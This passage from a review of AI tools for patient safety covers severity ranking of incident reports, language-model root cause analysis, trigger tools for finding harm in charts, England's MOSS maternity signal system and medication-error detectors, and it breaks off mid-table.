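Chen and colleagues ranked reports instead of sorting them into classes, since a team with limited time mainly needs to know what to read first. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model Meta released in July 2024, to give more severe reports higher scores. Their reports came from one Canadian health system and covered January 2017 to March 2025. They set aside a fifth of the reports for testing, which would include about 207 high-severity events.

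The researchers compared the model's ranking with one based on the severity ratings staff chose when they filed the reports, first for reports that an expert committee had reviewed and then for all reports.

| Top 200 reports | Committee-reviewed reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all severe events included, model | 83% | 77% |
| Share of all severe events included, staff ratings | 41% | 21% |
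| Positive predictive value, model | 86% | 81% |
| Positive predictive value, staff ratings | 42% | 24% |

Among the committee-reviewed reports, 39% of which were severe, staff ratings did hardly better than chance. This comparison is somewhat unfair to staff, because their ratings may have influenced which reports reached the committee. Among all reports, only 1% of which were severe, staff ratings were clearly informative, but the model's ranking was far better.

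The results for all 101,239 reports depend on the questionable assumption that none of the 98,564 reports the committee never saw were severe. If the hospital's screeners overlooked a severe event, a model would score worse for ranking it highly than for repeating their mistake. The committee-reviewed reports have more reliable labels, but they include only events that the screeners picked out. Chen and colleagues suggest having experts review a sample of the reports that screeners passed over.

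The test also differs from a safety team's weekly work because the model ranked about 20,000 reports at once, while this health system receives about 240 a week, two or three of them severe. The model's performance did hold up over time. When the researchers trained it on the earliest 70% of reports and tested it on the latest 20%, its top 200 still included 81% of the severe events. They have not yet tested it on incoming reports or at another health system.

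A study in radiation oncology, the treatment of cancer with radiation, shows that a model trained on one institution's incident reports can perform badly on reports from elsewhere. Beidler, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports*, trained an SVM and BlueBERT, a version of BERT for medical text, on reports from their department at the University of Washington. The full collection had 7,094 reports from 2012 to 2020. They then tested both models on SAFRON, an international database run by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

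The SVM had an AUC of 0.82 and BlueBERT 0.81 on reports from the department whose data they were trained on. Their AUCs on SAFRON reports were 0.42 and 0.56, roughly chance. After further training on about 340 SAFRON reports, BlueBERT reached 0.78. With a cut-off that flagged half of the 115 SAFRON test reports, it identified 31 of the 39 severe ones and wrongly flagged 27 others.

The drop may be partly due to different wording, but the two collections also define severity differently. The department scored reports from 0 to 4 on an index of near-miss risk, and the researchers counted 3 and 4 as severe. In SAFRON, they counted everything above "minor" as severe. A model could therefore apply the department's standard perfectly and still produce labels that differ from SAFRON's. The success of the extra training suggests that a hospital could adapt such a tool with a few hundred of its own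 reports, but people would have to label them first.

The people who rate reports may disagree with one another. In an earlier study at the same department, staff rated the severity of 59 reports, and their agreement was only 0.376 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Beidler and colleagues compared the individual ratings with the committee's consensus and found an AUC of 0.81. On the same reports, the SVM scored 0.85 and BlueBERT 0.76. The programs were therefore about as good as a typical colleague at predicting the committee's consensus.

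Incident reports often lack important details. One report, about staff using the wrong headrest for a single radiation session, did not include the part of the body treated or the total number of sessions. Without those details, neither a person nor a program can tell how much the mistake mattered.

Staff can disagree even about the type of an event. Wang, Coiera and colleagues cite an experiment in which 446 staff from seven hospitals judged 14 filmed scenarios. They reached no consensus on whether five of the scenarios showed a fall.

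### Identifying causes

To prevent incidents, hospitals also need to know why earlier ones happened. *Automatic Incident Triage in Radiation Oncology Incident Learning System*, a study of sorting incident reports by severity, makes this point and suggests that causes may be more useful than categories for bringing about change.

Hospitals usually investigate causes through root cause analysis. A team from several professions gathers evidence, reconstructs the sequence of events, and keeps asking "why" until it reaches problems the hospital can fix. For the invented report, the team might ask why the patient got a double dose and find that two strengths of the tablet came in similar boxes, a detail missing from the report. It might then ask who chose where to store them, which is also missing.

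Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, tested how well language models could analyse the root causes of incidents from written descriptions alone. They gave four models the descriptions of 19 published cases from a US reporting system for radiation oncology and asked for a root cause analysis of each. The models all dated from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Two medical physicists, who did not know which model had produced which analysis, then compared each one with the analysis by the reporting system's own expert panel.

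| Model | Panel's causes that the model found | Model's causes that matched the panel's | Model's causes that reviewers judged correct | Assessments that found unsupported or false details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 70% | 92% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 70% | 88% | 32% |
| Grok 3 | 72% | 61% | 82% | 29% |
| o3 | 69% | 66% | 77% | 61% |

The reviewers accepted many causes that the panel had not listed. The models may have found real causes that the panel left out, or the reviewers may have accepted causes that were merely plausible. Settling this would require more evidence from the hospitals concerned.

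The researchers reported that most of the unsupported details were minor and rarely changed the recommended action, but they did not formally grade their severity. The reviewers agreed on whether an answer contained such details only 79% of the time.

One of the 19 cases was a routine alert during treatment, with no harm and no failure in the workflow. Three models still listed causes. The fourth did not produce an analysis, which the experts considered the right reading of the case, but it failed under the scoring rules. Scoring every report as if it had a root cause gives models credit for naming one even when there is none.

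The models may also have seen the published cases in training, and the case descriptions may hint at the causes because experts had already studied the events. Either would make these cases easier to analyze than a fresh report. The team tried two private cases and found the results satisfactory, but had no expert analysis to compare them with.

Studies using ordinary incident reports found more errors. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Analysing Safety Risks in Healthcare Incident Reports*, Denecke and Paula (2025) ran Google's Gemma-2 9B, a small model from 2024, on a laptop to analyse 10,063 reports from Switzerland's national database. They checked the results for 100 reports by hand. The model was right about the cause in 84% of these and about contributing factors, the secondary conditions that made an event more likely or more serious, in 72%. For nine reports, it listed contributing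 factors although the text described none.

In one of these reports, a patient received the wrong oxycodone product, and the text mentioned monitoring the patient. The model listed "inadequate patient monitoring" and the lack of a double-check system as contributing factors, even though the prompt limited it to information from the text. Both factors are common in medication errors, so they would look reasonable to anyone who did not check the report.

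Larger models made similar mistakes. *Is LLM a Reliable Risk Detector?* (Zhang and Gu, 2025) tested five models on 115 Japanese reports about electronic record systems, asking them to identify which of 21 risk factors were present. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, had the highest F1, at 0.59. It found 75% of the factors that human experts had identified, but the experts had not identified about half of the factors it named. GPT-4o found 63%, and a similar share of the factors it named were ones the experts had not identified. Even so, evaluators rated GPT-4o's explanations 4.28 out of 5 on average, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the model has named the right factor.

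Wang and colleagues compared four models using 300 finished investigation reports in which experts had labelled 1,338 contributing factors. The best, a fine-tuned BERT, reached an F1 of 0.64, ahead of three models that generate text (LLaMA2, GPT2 and Phi-2). The BERT model often labelled organizational factors as personal ones, which could lead a hospital to retrain a nurse when the problem was the staffing plan.

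Human investigators have a similar tendency. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* examined 300 investigations and found that 70 named no contributing factor. In the others, 47% of the classifications that researchers assigned to contributing factors were at the level of the individual. A model trained on such reports could match them closely and still direct attention away from equipment, workload and management.

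### What a hospital can learn from sorted reports

Sorting incident reports can make patterns easier to find. *Quantitative Risk Assessment in Radiation Oncology via LLM-Powered Root Cause Analysis* (Wang, Najad-Davarani and colleagues, 2025), from the Miami group behind the 19-case study, used a language model to analyse 254 incidents from the group's own institution. The result was a database that staff can search by cause. Its counts are only as accurate as the individual labels. If a model tends to add "lack of double-checking" to medication errors, that will appear to be the hospital's most common problem.

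*Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* explains that the choice of categories also influences which safety problems people recognize and address. Suppose a software update makes a system display doses in the wrong unit. A program might correctly file the resulting reports under "medications", "documentation" and "others", and nobody would see that they had the same cause.

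Someone must still work out what a group of reports has in common, change something on the ward, and check whether the incidents become less frequent. The main studies of sorting and ranking measured how often the AI agreed with human labels, and did not follow any report to a change in care. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, finds little real-world evidence on the effects of using AI to review safety events, although some hospitals have already adopted such tools.

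IHI also warns that AI summaries of reports with too little detail may give generalities instead of root causes. Many reports are short, with a median of 44 words in the Washington department and 23 in Würzburg. In the study of 19 radiation cases, longer descriptions correlated weakly with better analyses.

A hospital in Singapore has therefore used AI to help staff write fuller reports. In *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)*, Teo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that turns a nursing supervisor's spoken account into a structured draft. The tool marks missing information, such as an unexplained cause, and the supervisor must fill the gaps and check the text before filing the report. The team does not name the underlying language model.

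Two reviewers compared 75 reports written with the AI tool in early 2026 with 75 conventional ones from mid-2025. The AI-assisted reports scored about two points higher for completeness than the conventional ones, which averaged 11.8. Part of this gain may reflect who used the tool, since use was voluntary and recorded for only about 40% of eligible reports. The completeness checklist and the tool's prompts also came from the same World Health Organization model, so the tool prompted supervisors for much of what the reviewers scored.

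Fuller reports still cover only the events that staff choose to report. If a hospital's count of medication reports doubles, even perfect sorting cannot show whether staff are making more errors or reporting more of them.

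## Finding unreported harm in patient records

Incident reporting misses most harm, but staff often record signs of it in the patient's chart. They note a new bruise, order an antidote or send the patient back to surgery, without calling these adverse events. Safety teams have searched charts for such signs by hand for decades, and software can now do much of the searching. The software is accurate enough to help choose which charts people should read, but not to count harm without human review.

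### Trigger tools

A trigger tool is a checklist of signs in a patient's record that the patient may have been harmed. Typical triggers are an antidote to an opioid or a blood thinner, an unplanned return to the operating theatre, and a sharp fall in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. A trigger does not prove harm, since a doctor may give an antidote as a precaution.

Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson (2025) reviewed 100 studies of trigger tools in *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*. Typically, a nurse screens charts for triggers, and a doctor then reads the charts that contain one and decides whether care caused harm. Most of the studies used the Global Trigger Tool, which the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) developed in 2003. Hospitals often adapt its 53 triggers. *Detection of adverse events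 in older adults undergoing surgery* describes a German version with seven extra triggers for older patients, such as new confusion. Its developers dropped a trigger for stays of more than six hours in the emergency department because they could not determine the exact length of stay.

On average, the Global Trigger Tool had a sensitivity of 86.6% and a positive predictive value of 54.5%, so nearly half of the charts it flagged contained no adverse event. These averages are rough because only 10 of the 75 studies that used the tool reported such values, and the reviewers gave small and large studies equal weight. In an earlier review of eight studies, the positive predictive value was 30.4%.

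How accurately triggers detect harm depends heavily on where developers set each cut-off. *Application and evaluation of the global trigger tool approach* (2025) tested triggers for drug harm in older inpatients and found a positive predictive value of 41.5%. Some triggers, including a very high haemoglobin and the use of certain laxatives, flagged records but identified no drug harm. Older people often need laxatives for reasons unrelated to their other drugs.

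Simple rules can find triggers in coded data without AI, for example by checking every laboratory result, and hospitals used such rules long before language models existed. *Automatically Recognizing Medication and Adverse Event Information* cites a comparison covering 2,137 admissions, in which a rule-based system called HELP detected as many adverse drug events as manual chart review, though the two methods may not have found the same events.

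Automatic screening also leaves many records for people to review. In *Multicenter Trial of the Emergency Department Trigger Tool for Adverse Event Detection*, Griffey, Schneider and colleagues screened 452,719 records from three sites by computer and found at least one trigger in 187,345 (41%). That is too many for any hospital's doctors to read, so the team sampled the records most likely to contain harm.

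AI can help at both stages. It can look for triggers that appear only in free text. It can also read the flagged charts and give a provisional judgement, leaving fewer for the doctor to check.

### From a note to a flag

Consider an invented note, written three days after an operation:

> Day 3 after hip repair. Clot in leg 2019
> Enoxaparin started yest. Large bruise L thigh today, Hb 12.1 to 9.2
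> Prob due to LMWH. No sign of GI bleeding

Enoxaparin, a low-molecular-weight heparin (LMWH), thins the blood to prevent clots. "Hb" is haemoglobin, which falls when a patient bleeds. The doctor suspects that the drug made the patient bleed into the thigh. A conventional program needs several steps to extract that suspicion.

It begins by splitting the text into sentences and words. In this note, the full stop after "yest" could mark an abbreviation, the end of a sentence, or both, and none of the three lines ends with a full stop. The scoping review *Adverse drug event detection using natural language processing* (Murphy, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2023) found that standard splitting tools often fail on clinical notes. Four of the teams in the review built their own tools.

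The program then normalizes the text, reducing different forms of a term to one. It turns "bleeding" and "bled" into "bleed", expands "Hb", and uses a medical dictionary to link "LMWH" with enoxaparin. This step can fail. Murphy and colleagues give the example of a program that missed kidney damage from the antibiotic gentamicin because the note called the drug "genta".

The program must then handle negation, as in "No sign of GI bleeding". One system in the review treated "no source of bleeding" as a bleeding event. The program must also recognize that "prob" means the drug's role is only suspected.

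Ordering events in time is harder. The 2019 clot happened years before this admission, so this hospital stay cannot have caused it. If a note written before the first dose of enoxaparin had mentioned the bruise, the drug could not have caused the bruise. To work this out, the program has to convert "today" and "yest" into dates and compare several notes. Staff also copy text from one note to the next, so an old problem can look new.

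Finally, the program labels enoxaparin as a drug and the bruise as a medical problem, then determines whether the note links them as cause and effect. Most pairs have no such link. In one Spanish data set, there were 222 unrelated drug-disease pairs for every adverse drug reaction.

A human reviewer then opens the chart to confirm the event. In this case the reviewer might well disagree with the note, because a hip operation can itself cause a large bruise and a fall in haemoglobin. The dose, the patient's kidney function and the haemoglobin readings straight after surgery would help the reviewer decide.

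*Preprocessing narrative texts in electronic medical records to identify hospital adverse events* (2025) is a scoping review of how notes are prepared for analysis. Jafarpour, Wu and colleagues searched nine databases and kept 48 of 3,264 studies. They concluded that careful preparation improves the detection of adverse events, but that the field lacks a complete pipeline for preparing notes for this purpose, a system robust enough for the volume of notes that hospitals produce, and a proper way to place events in time.

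Large language models handle several of these steps internally. They split and normalize text, and a capable model will usually understand "no sign of GI bleeding" without a separate rule. *Extracting adverse event nature, severity, timelines and resulting interventions from clinical notes* (2026) tested GPT-4 using only prompts, with no examples or further training. The notes came from patients who had received CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment that uses re-engineered immune cells. The researchers gave GPT-4 each note with four separate prompts, which asked for the adverse events, their dates, the treatment given in response, and a severity grade for two well-known complications.

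The team used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and limited each input to 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so the model read one note at a time. It could not link events across notes, such as a drug in Monday's note and a later bruise in Wednesday's. Newer models accept much longer texts, but someone must still choose which notes to include and check the resulting sequence of events. In *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events*, Semenov and colleagues (2026) used software to retrieve relevant passages for the models to read and kept people in the process. Jafarpour and colleagues also caution that developers still need to identify the features that matter for each type of harm.

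### What the high scores measured

Much of the work on clinical notes is about drug harm. According to Murphy and colleagues, voluntary reports capture fewer than 1% of adverse drug events. Pharmacists who read charts can find up to 20 times as many, but hospitals can't afford to have them read every chart.

The review covers 29 studies found in a July 2021 search. Nine of the systems had separate scores for recognizing adverse drug events in notes. Their F1 scores across all types of term ranged from 0.81 to 0.93, but eight of the nine scored below 0.53 on adverse drug events. The overall scores are high because most of the terms are things such as drug names and doses, which are easier to recognize.

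Much of the difficulty lies in identifying the causal link between a drug and a symptom. One sentence in the review describes a patient who took furosemide, a diuretic, developed low blood pressure and then needed norepinephrine. The low blood pressure is a harm caused by the furosemide and the reason for giving norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure. Murphy and colleagues therefore recommend labelling an adverse drug event as a relation between a drug and a symptom rather than as a kind of symptom.

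Katz and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty when they tested programs on primary care notes already known to contain an adverse drug event. F1 averaged 0.455 when a program had to find the drug, find the harm and connect them. Connecting them was the weakest step.

Labelled examples are also scarce, since experts have to read every training note. One Spanish team took about a year to label 75 documents. Only one of the 29 studies tested its system on outside data, and none described a system in clinical use.

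The 2026 review by De Micco and colleagues in the journal *Safety* covers 15 studies, only three of which searched patient records. The review gives a more optimistic impression because it reports several AUCs above 0.9, but these all come from sorting incident reports and medication safety reports or from a simulation of under-reporting in drug trials, not from searching records.

One of the three is the Swedish study in which a model had an F1 of 0.84 for picking out relevant terms and 0.70 for linking them. Another compared a text-mining program for pressure ulcers with the Global Trigger Tool and found that the program had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. If a hospital used that program on 10,000 inpatients and 2.7% of them had a pressure ulcer, the rate that Bates and colleagues give, the program would find 189 of the 270 patients with ulcers and wrongly flag about 490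 others. So 28% of its flags would be correct.

The third study is the search of nearly 300,000 notes that uncovered 34 unreported serious incidents. Its positive predictive value was also 28%, and the review lists a sample of 121, which suggests that people had to check only 121 flagged cases to find the 34. These figures don't show how many other incidents the program missed, which people could estimate only by reading a sample of the notes it didn't flag.

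### Recent tests against chart review

In *Accuracy of EMR-based algorithms for Adverse Event Detection*, Southern, Cheligeer and colleagues (2026) built 17 algorithms to detect either specific types of harm or any adverse event. They tested the algorithms on records from one large hospital and compared the results with a chart review. Reviewers read 10,939 charts from 2017 to 2022 and found at least one adverse event in 2,069 patients.

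Two recent studies tested OpenAI models on narrower tasks. *irAE-GPT* (2026) looked for harm from immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that can make the immune system attack healthy organs. It covered 442 patients from two hospital record systems and seven clinical trials. *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record* (Miranti, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model from 2024 on screening for surgical wound infections at Stanford. The table shows their results beside the averages for the manual trigger tool.

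| Method | Harm sought | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool, used by people | Any adverse event | 86.6% | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| Algorithms of Southern and colleagues | Any adverse event | 63% | 94% | 72% |
| GPT-4o in *irAE-GPT* | Immune reactions to cancer drugs | 74–88% | 85–94% | Moderate |
| GPT-4o mini, tested by Miranti and colleagues | Surgical site infection | 100% | 69.4% | Not stated |

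The rows can't be ranked against each other because the patients, harms and reviewers differ. Southern and colleagues' algorithms missed more than a third of the patients with harm, but when they flagged a patient they were usually right. The flags were usually right partly because the algorithms looked for any adverse event, which about 19% of the patients had. Individual types of harm were much rarer, affecting 0.2% to 6.0% of patients. For a type that affects 0.2% of patients, only about 5% of flags would be correct, even with the highest sensitivity and specificity the team reports for any algorithm (100% and 96%).

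*Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* (2025) describes a language model that searched for immune-related harm with an average sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 94%, yet only about 15% of its flags were correct. These figures are consistent with a harm that occurs in roughly one encounter in 90. The review recommends using such output to decide what to read first, not as a final label.

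The patients in *irAE-GPT* were a more favourable test group because all had taken drugs known to cause this kind of harm, and 64 of the 442 had inflamed lungs. Even so, the model too often identified harms that patients did not have. *AI finds drug safety signals in clinical notes* (2026), from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, gives the model's average F1 scores as 0.56, 0.66 and 0.62 in the three groups of patients, and suggests that a model might need at least 0.80 to drive automated clinical decisions.

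False flags matter less when a person checks every flag. Miranti and colleagues' model missed no infections in the test and reduced the manual screening workload by 66%. If that means it cleared 66% of the cases, only about one flag in seven was a real infection, but the infection team still had far fewer cases to review. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* cites a larger reduction from a fine-tuned BERT-type model, which cut the review of about 9,000 patients' charts from nine weeks to ten minutes.

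*Screening for Emergency Department Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis Using Large Language Models* (2026) is the closest match to the manual two-stage method. It used records from ten emergency departments in one US health system. Automatic triggers first flagged patients who might have had a missed diagnosis, such as those who came back within 72 hours and were admitted. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, then read the records, and emergency doctors reviewed random samples for comparison.

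For the 72-hour returns, the model identified 85.7% of the missed diagnoses that the doctors had found, and 97% of the cases it marked as having no missed diagnosis had none. For patients who returned and needed intensive care within ten days, it identified every missed diagnosis. The researchers also tried a new trigger for returns within nine days, where the combined method had a positive predictive value of 45% and overlooked no missed diagnoses in 40 blinded cases, though 40 cases are too few to show that it rarely overlooks one.

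A hospital also cannot assume that another model would behave the same way. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* (2026) tested several commercial models on 288 encounters that triggers had selected. The models were about equally good at telling cases with a missed diagnosis from cases without one, but they used different thresholds for yes-or-no answers. A hospital that changed models could therefore see its count of suspected missed diagnoses rise or fall with no change in care.

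### Harm that the chart does not show

All these tests compare software with people who read the same records, so they measure only how much of the documented harm a tool finds. The 63% sensitivity reported by Southern and colleagues does not count harm that nobody wrote down. If a patient becomes confused overnight and no one assesses them, neither the reviewer nor the software can find the episode. The same is true of a bleed that starts after the patient goes home and is treated at another hospital. Asking patients after discharge can reveal some of this harm, and Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues note that one method may find an event that another misses.

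Triggers can also miss harm. In the study by Griffey and colleagues, 265,374 records contained no trigger. A language model that reviews only flagged records would miss any harm in these. The sensitivities in the emergency department study have the same limit because they cover only patients whom a trigger had selected.

Reviewers also disagree about what they read. Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues include a Japanese study of 200 records in which two independent reviewers put the share of patients with harm at 28% and 25%. Disagreement also affects the labels used to train software. Murphy and colleagues found data sets in which annotators had marked "acute bleeding" in one note and only "bleeding" in another. In three studies, programs picked out items that the annotators had overlooked or marked inconsistently, and these findings were scored as errors by the programs.

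Better software will not remove this problem. Reviewers of the invented note may blame the bruise on enoxaparin or on the operation, or may consider it an ordinary part of recovery and not harm. A model trained on one team's decisions will reproduce that team's view, so two hospitals with identical care could report different rates of harm.

### England's warning system

Counting deaths avoids some of these difficulties, because deaths are hard to overlook and can be identified without interpreting notes. The first working part of England's new national warning system counts deaths.

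In June 2025 the UK government's *World-first AI system to warn of NHS patient safety concerns* announced software that would scan data from across the National Health Service (NHS). When complete, the software "could analyse" hospital databases for patterns of abuse, serious injury and death, and the health-care regulator would send inspectors where it raised concerns. The announcement described a maternity system as the start of the rollout.

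That part is in use. NHS England's *Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS) standard operating procedures* date from November 2025, and the rollout to all maternity services was under way the following month. MOSS first counted stillbirths at term (from 37 weeks of pregnancy) and deaths of term babies within 28 days of birth. By July 2026, it also counted moderate and severe brain injuries from lack of oxygen, according to NHS England's *Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS) transparency notice*.

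MOSS uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a statistical technique from the 1950s. It does not read notes, and its published method involves no machine learning. The chart keeps a running total of the difference between actual and expected events, with the expected number calculated from the national average and the number of births at the unit. If a unit should expect 0.5 events a month and has one, two and one in successive months, the total goes from 0.5 to 2.0 to 2.5. Months without an event bring it down again.

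When the total crosses a threshold, MOSS sends an alert. NHS England's *Annex 8* defines an amber signal as 95% statistical confidence that the rate has at least doubled, and a red signal as 99% confidence. The unit's leaders must then check the safety of the labour ward and share the result within eight working days. For a red signal, someone from outside the hospital trust must also review the check.

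The percentages are easy to misread because the share of signals that turn out to be real also depends on how many units are getting worse, just as a positive predictive value depends on how common the harm is. If few units are getting worse, chance will account for a larger share of the alerts. In its operating procedures, NHS England describes an amber signal as a 95% chance that the increase is real, though it also stresses that a signal does not necessarily mean a service is unsafe.

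The evidence for MOSS is still limited. NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) cites a retrospective analysis in which the method would have produced signals at units that later had serious incidents, including East Kent and Nottingham. It also quotes a midwife at a pilot hospital who found that the checks brought staff together. Detecting known failures is a reasonable first test, but a full evaluation would also count the signals at units without serious problems and test whether the checks reduced deaths and injuries. No such independent evaluation appears to have been published. NHS England's planned twice-yearly public reports could supply some of the figures.

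It is also unclear whether the wider system, the part meant to use AI on hospital databases and staff reports, has gone beyond development.

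## Catching medication errors

A chart search finds drug harm only after the patient has suffered it. But several people usually handle a wrong prescription before the patient takes the drug, and software can check it at each step. Developers have built tools for most of these steps but have tested most of the tools only on old data. The newest tools, which use language models, often detect a problem with a patient's drugs but recommend the wrong remedy.

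In a hypothetical case, a 78-year-old woman who takes methotrexate once a week for arthritis is admitted to hospital with a broken hip. The doctor copying out her medication list orders it once a day instead, which could kill her. A pharmacist checks the order, and a nurse gives the tablet. When she leaves, someone writes a new list for her family doctor, who may later review all her drugs. The table shows where AI could help in this process.

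| Step | Input | Method | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a drug | The order, the patient's details, past orders | Compare the order with usual practice | A flag on unusual orders | Flags rare but correct orders and passes common mistakes |
| Showing alerts | Existing alerts and how staff responded | Predict which alerts staff will ignore | Fewer alerts | Hides a warning that staff needed |
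| Admission and discharge | Notes, pharmacy records, photographs of pills | Extract the drugs and compare the lists | A list with the differences marked | Lists a drug the patient has stopped taking |
| Preparing a drug | Video from a head-worn camera | Read the labels on vials and syringes | A warning if they do not match | Cannot tell whether the drug suits the patient |
| Reviewing all drugs | The whole record | Prompt a language model | Problems and recommended changes | Finds the problem but recommends an unsuitable change |

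Most early research on AI and drug harm tried to predict how a patient would react to a drug, not to catch medication errors. *Key use cases for artificial intelligence* (Syrowatka, Song and colleagues, 2022), a scoping review from the same group as Bates and colleagues' review, included 78 articles published up to September 2020. Of these, 67 tried to predict which patients a drug would harm (34), whether it would work (18), what dose to give (14) or which drug to choose (3), with some overlap. The other 11 concerned early detection, and only four of those looked for medication errors. In 73 of the 78, the researchers only developed a model and measured its technical performance.

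*Machine learning for medication error detection*, a scoping review of 22 studies published from 2015 to April 2025, finds two main approaches. Most of the studies use models built from decision trees to detect prescribing errors in coded data. A smaller group uses neural networks to analyse images or video for errors in giving drugs. The review also finds that there has been little testing in real care and that the studies differ in what they label as an error.

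### Spotting unusual prescriptions

Many hospitals already have a program that checks each medication order against a database of rules about doses, allergies and drugs that should not be combined, and shows an alert when an order breaks a rule. Staff override up to 96% of these alerts, according to *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024). *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff at one Canadian institution overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023.

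Rules also miss any error that nobody wrote a rule for. An outlier detector instead compares each order with past orders. If nearly every earlier patient with arthritis took methotrexate weekly, the detector flags a daily order as improbable. However, unusual orders are often correct, and the detector can miss a mistake that so many doctors make that it looks normal.

The best-known product of this kind is MedAware. Researchers tested it on 78,017 orders from 2016 to 2018 in an internal medicine department at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. For the first several months, it ran without showing doctors its alerts. Syrowatka and colleagues report that MedAware raised alerts on 0.4% of orders, compared with 37.1% for the hospital's rule-based system, and that 85% of MedAware's alerts were clinically relevant, compared with 16% of the older system's. Graafsma and colleagues report that 43% of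 MedAware's alerts led to a change in treatment, compared with 5.3% of the older system's.

These percentages favour MedAware, but the totals do not. If the rates hold for all alerts, 1,000 orders would produce the following:

| Per 1,000 orders | Rule-based system | MedAware |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 371 | 4 |
| Clinically relevant alerts | 59 | 3.4 |
| Alerts that led to a change | 20 | 1.7 |

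*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that MedAware prompted over eight times as many prescribing changes as the old system, but this is true only per alert. In total, the old system prompted about 11 times as many changes as MedAware. A hospital that replaced its rule-based alerts with MedAware would have far fewer interruptions but would also lose most of its useful warnings.

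MedAware makes more sense as an addition to rule-based alerts. In a study at two Boston medical centres, also described in *Partnerships to advance patient safety*, 68.2% of its 10,668 alerts were ones the existing system would not have raised. Reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample of the alerts clinically valid. In the Israeli study, 60% of the alerts came after the doctor had prescribed the drug, when something in the patient's record changed. A rule that runs only when a drug is ordered cannot catch one that becomes dangerous three days later because the patient's kidneys are failing.

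Graafsma and colleagues list no sensitivity for MedAware, so the share of errors it misses is unknown. They report that a different outlier detector, at a Canadian mother-and-child hospital, found only 26% of atypical orders, and that 35% of its flags were correct. When it assessed all of a patient's drugs together, it found 75% of atypical cases, and 49% of its flags were correct.

Developers can also train a model on pharmacists' past decisions. Johns, Guendouz and colleagues (2025) used 2,059,847 prescription lines from Strasbourg's university hospital, where each line was one drug ordered for one patient. Pharmacists had stepped in on 12.7% of them. The inputs were the drug, its class and route, the patient's age, sex and department, and eight blood results, each recorded as "missing", "low", "normal" or "high". The better of two models flagged 46% of the lines where pharmacists had stepped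 in, and 80% of its flags were correct.

In everyday use, the share of flags that are correct would probably be lower than 80%. The reported accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are consistent with each other only if about 22% of the test lines needed a pharmacist. At the hospital's actual rate of 12.7%, about 69% of flags would be correct with the same sensitivity and specificity. The team also reports a cut-off with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 95%, but no model with the reported AUC of 0.83 could achieve both.

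The model also has little means of detecting daily methotrexate as an error or detecting interactions between drugs, because its listed inputs do not include the dosing schedule, the diagnosis or the patient's other drugs. It learned from what pharmacists did, so if they overlooked a mistake, that order is labeled as correct in the training data. Pharmacists could use such a model to decide which orders to read first, but if they read only the flagged ones, they would miss more than half of the problems.

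A few developers have begun to test prescription checkers outside the hospitals where they were developed. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* describes a tool that combines written rules with a trained model. Reviewers judged 76 of 88 alerts (86.4%) clinically useful at the hospital that developed it, 82 of 310 (26.5%) at a second hospital, and 77 of 117 (65.8%) at a third.

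The lower share of useful alerts at the second hospital may partly reflect a stricter definition of "useful". Reviewers there counted 82 alerts as useful, and pharmacists intervened on the same number. At the first hospital, reviewers called 76 alerts useful, but pharmacists intervened on only 12. The tool did better at the second hospital when measured by the share of alerts that led to an intervention (26.5%, compared with 13.6% at the first).

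The Israeli MedAware study also appears in a review of rural health care, although it took place in a 1,800-bed university hospital. Kim, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *Improving rural medication safety with AI*, included 12 studies from nine countries. They accepted any paper on "technology", and several of the 12 do not concern AI. One covers a dispensing robot in France, another covers pharmacists who check orders remotely, and a third covers barcode scanning and electronic records.

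Kim and colleagues state in their abstract that machine-learning surveillance reduces prescribing and transcription errors by 34% to 80%, but no such reduction appears among the 12 entries in their summary table. The largest falls in the table followed the introduction of a dispensing robot and automated cabinets, with administration errors down 53% overall, wrong-dose errors down 79.1% and wrong-drug errors down 93.7%. The review usefully describes obstacles in small hospitals, such as cost and poor links between record systems, but it does not show that AI has reduced medication errors in rural areas.

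### Filtering alerts

An alert filter leaves the rules in place and selects which of their alerts to show. Graafsma and colleagues searched up to May 2023 and found 10 studies that used AI to improve hospital medication alerts, including both filters and outlier detectors. Hospitals had put two of the tools into practice, and no team had tested its tool on patients from another institution. In five studies, the number of alerts fell by 14% to 90%.

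To develop such a filter, researchers at a US university medical centre trained several models to predict which alerts staff would ignore, using 3,481,634 alerts from 2019 and records of how staff responded to each. Before comparing the models, they asked doctors and pharmacists how many useful alerts a filter could acceptably hide, and set the limit at 1%. Within that limit, the weakest model removed 14% of alerts and the best removed 54.1%. Staff had acted on 19.2% of the alerts that the best model kept.

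For every 100,000 alerts, those figures give this result:

| | Staff would act | Staff would ignore | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter shows the alert | 8,813 | 37,087 | 45,900 |
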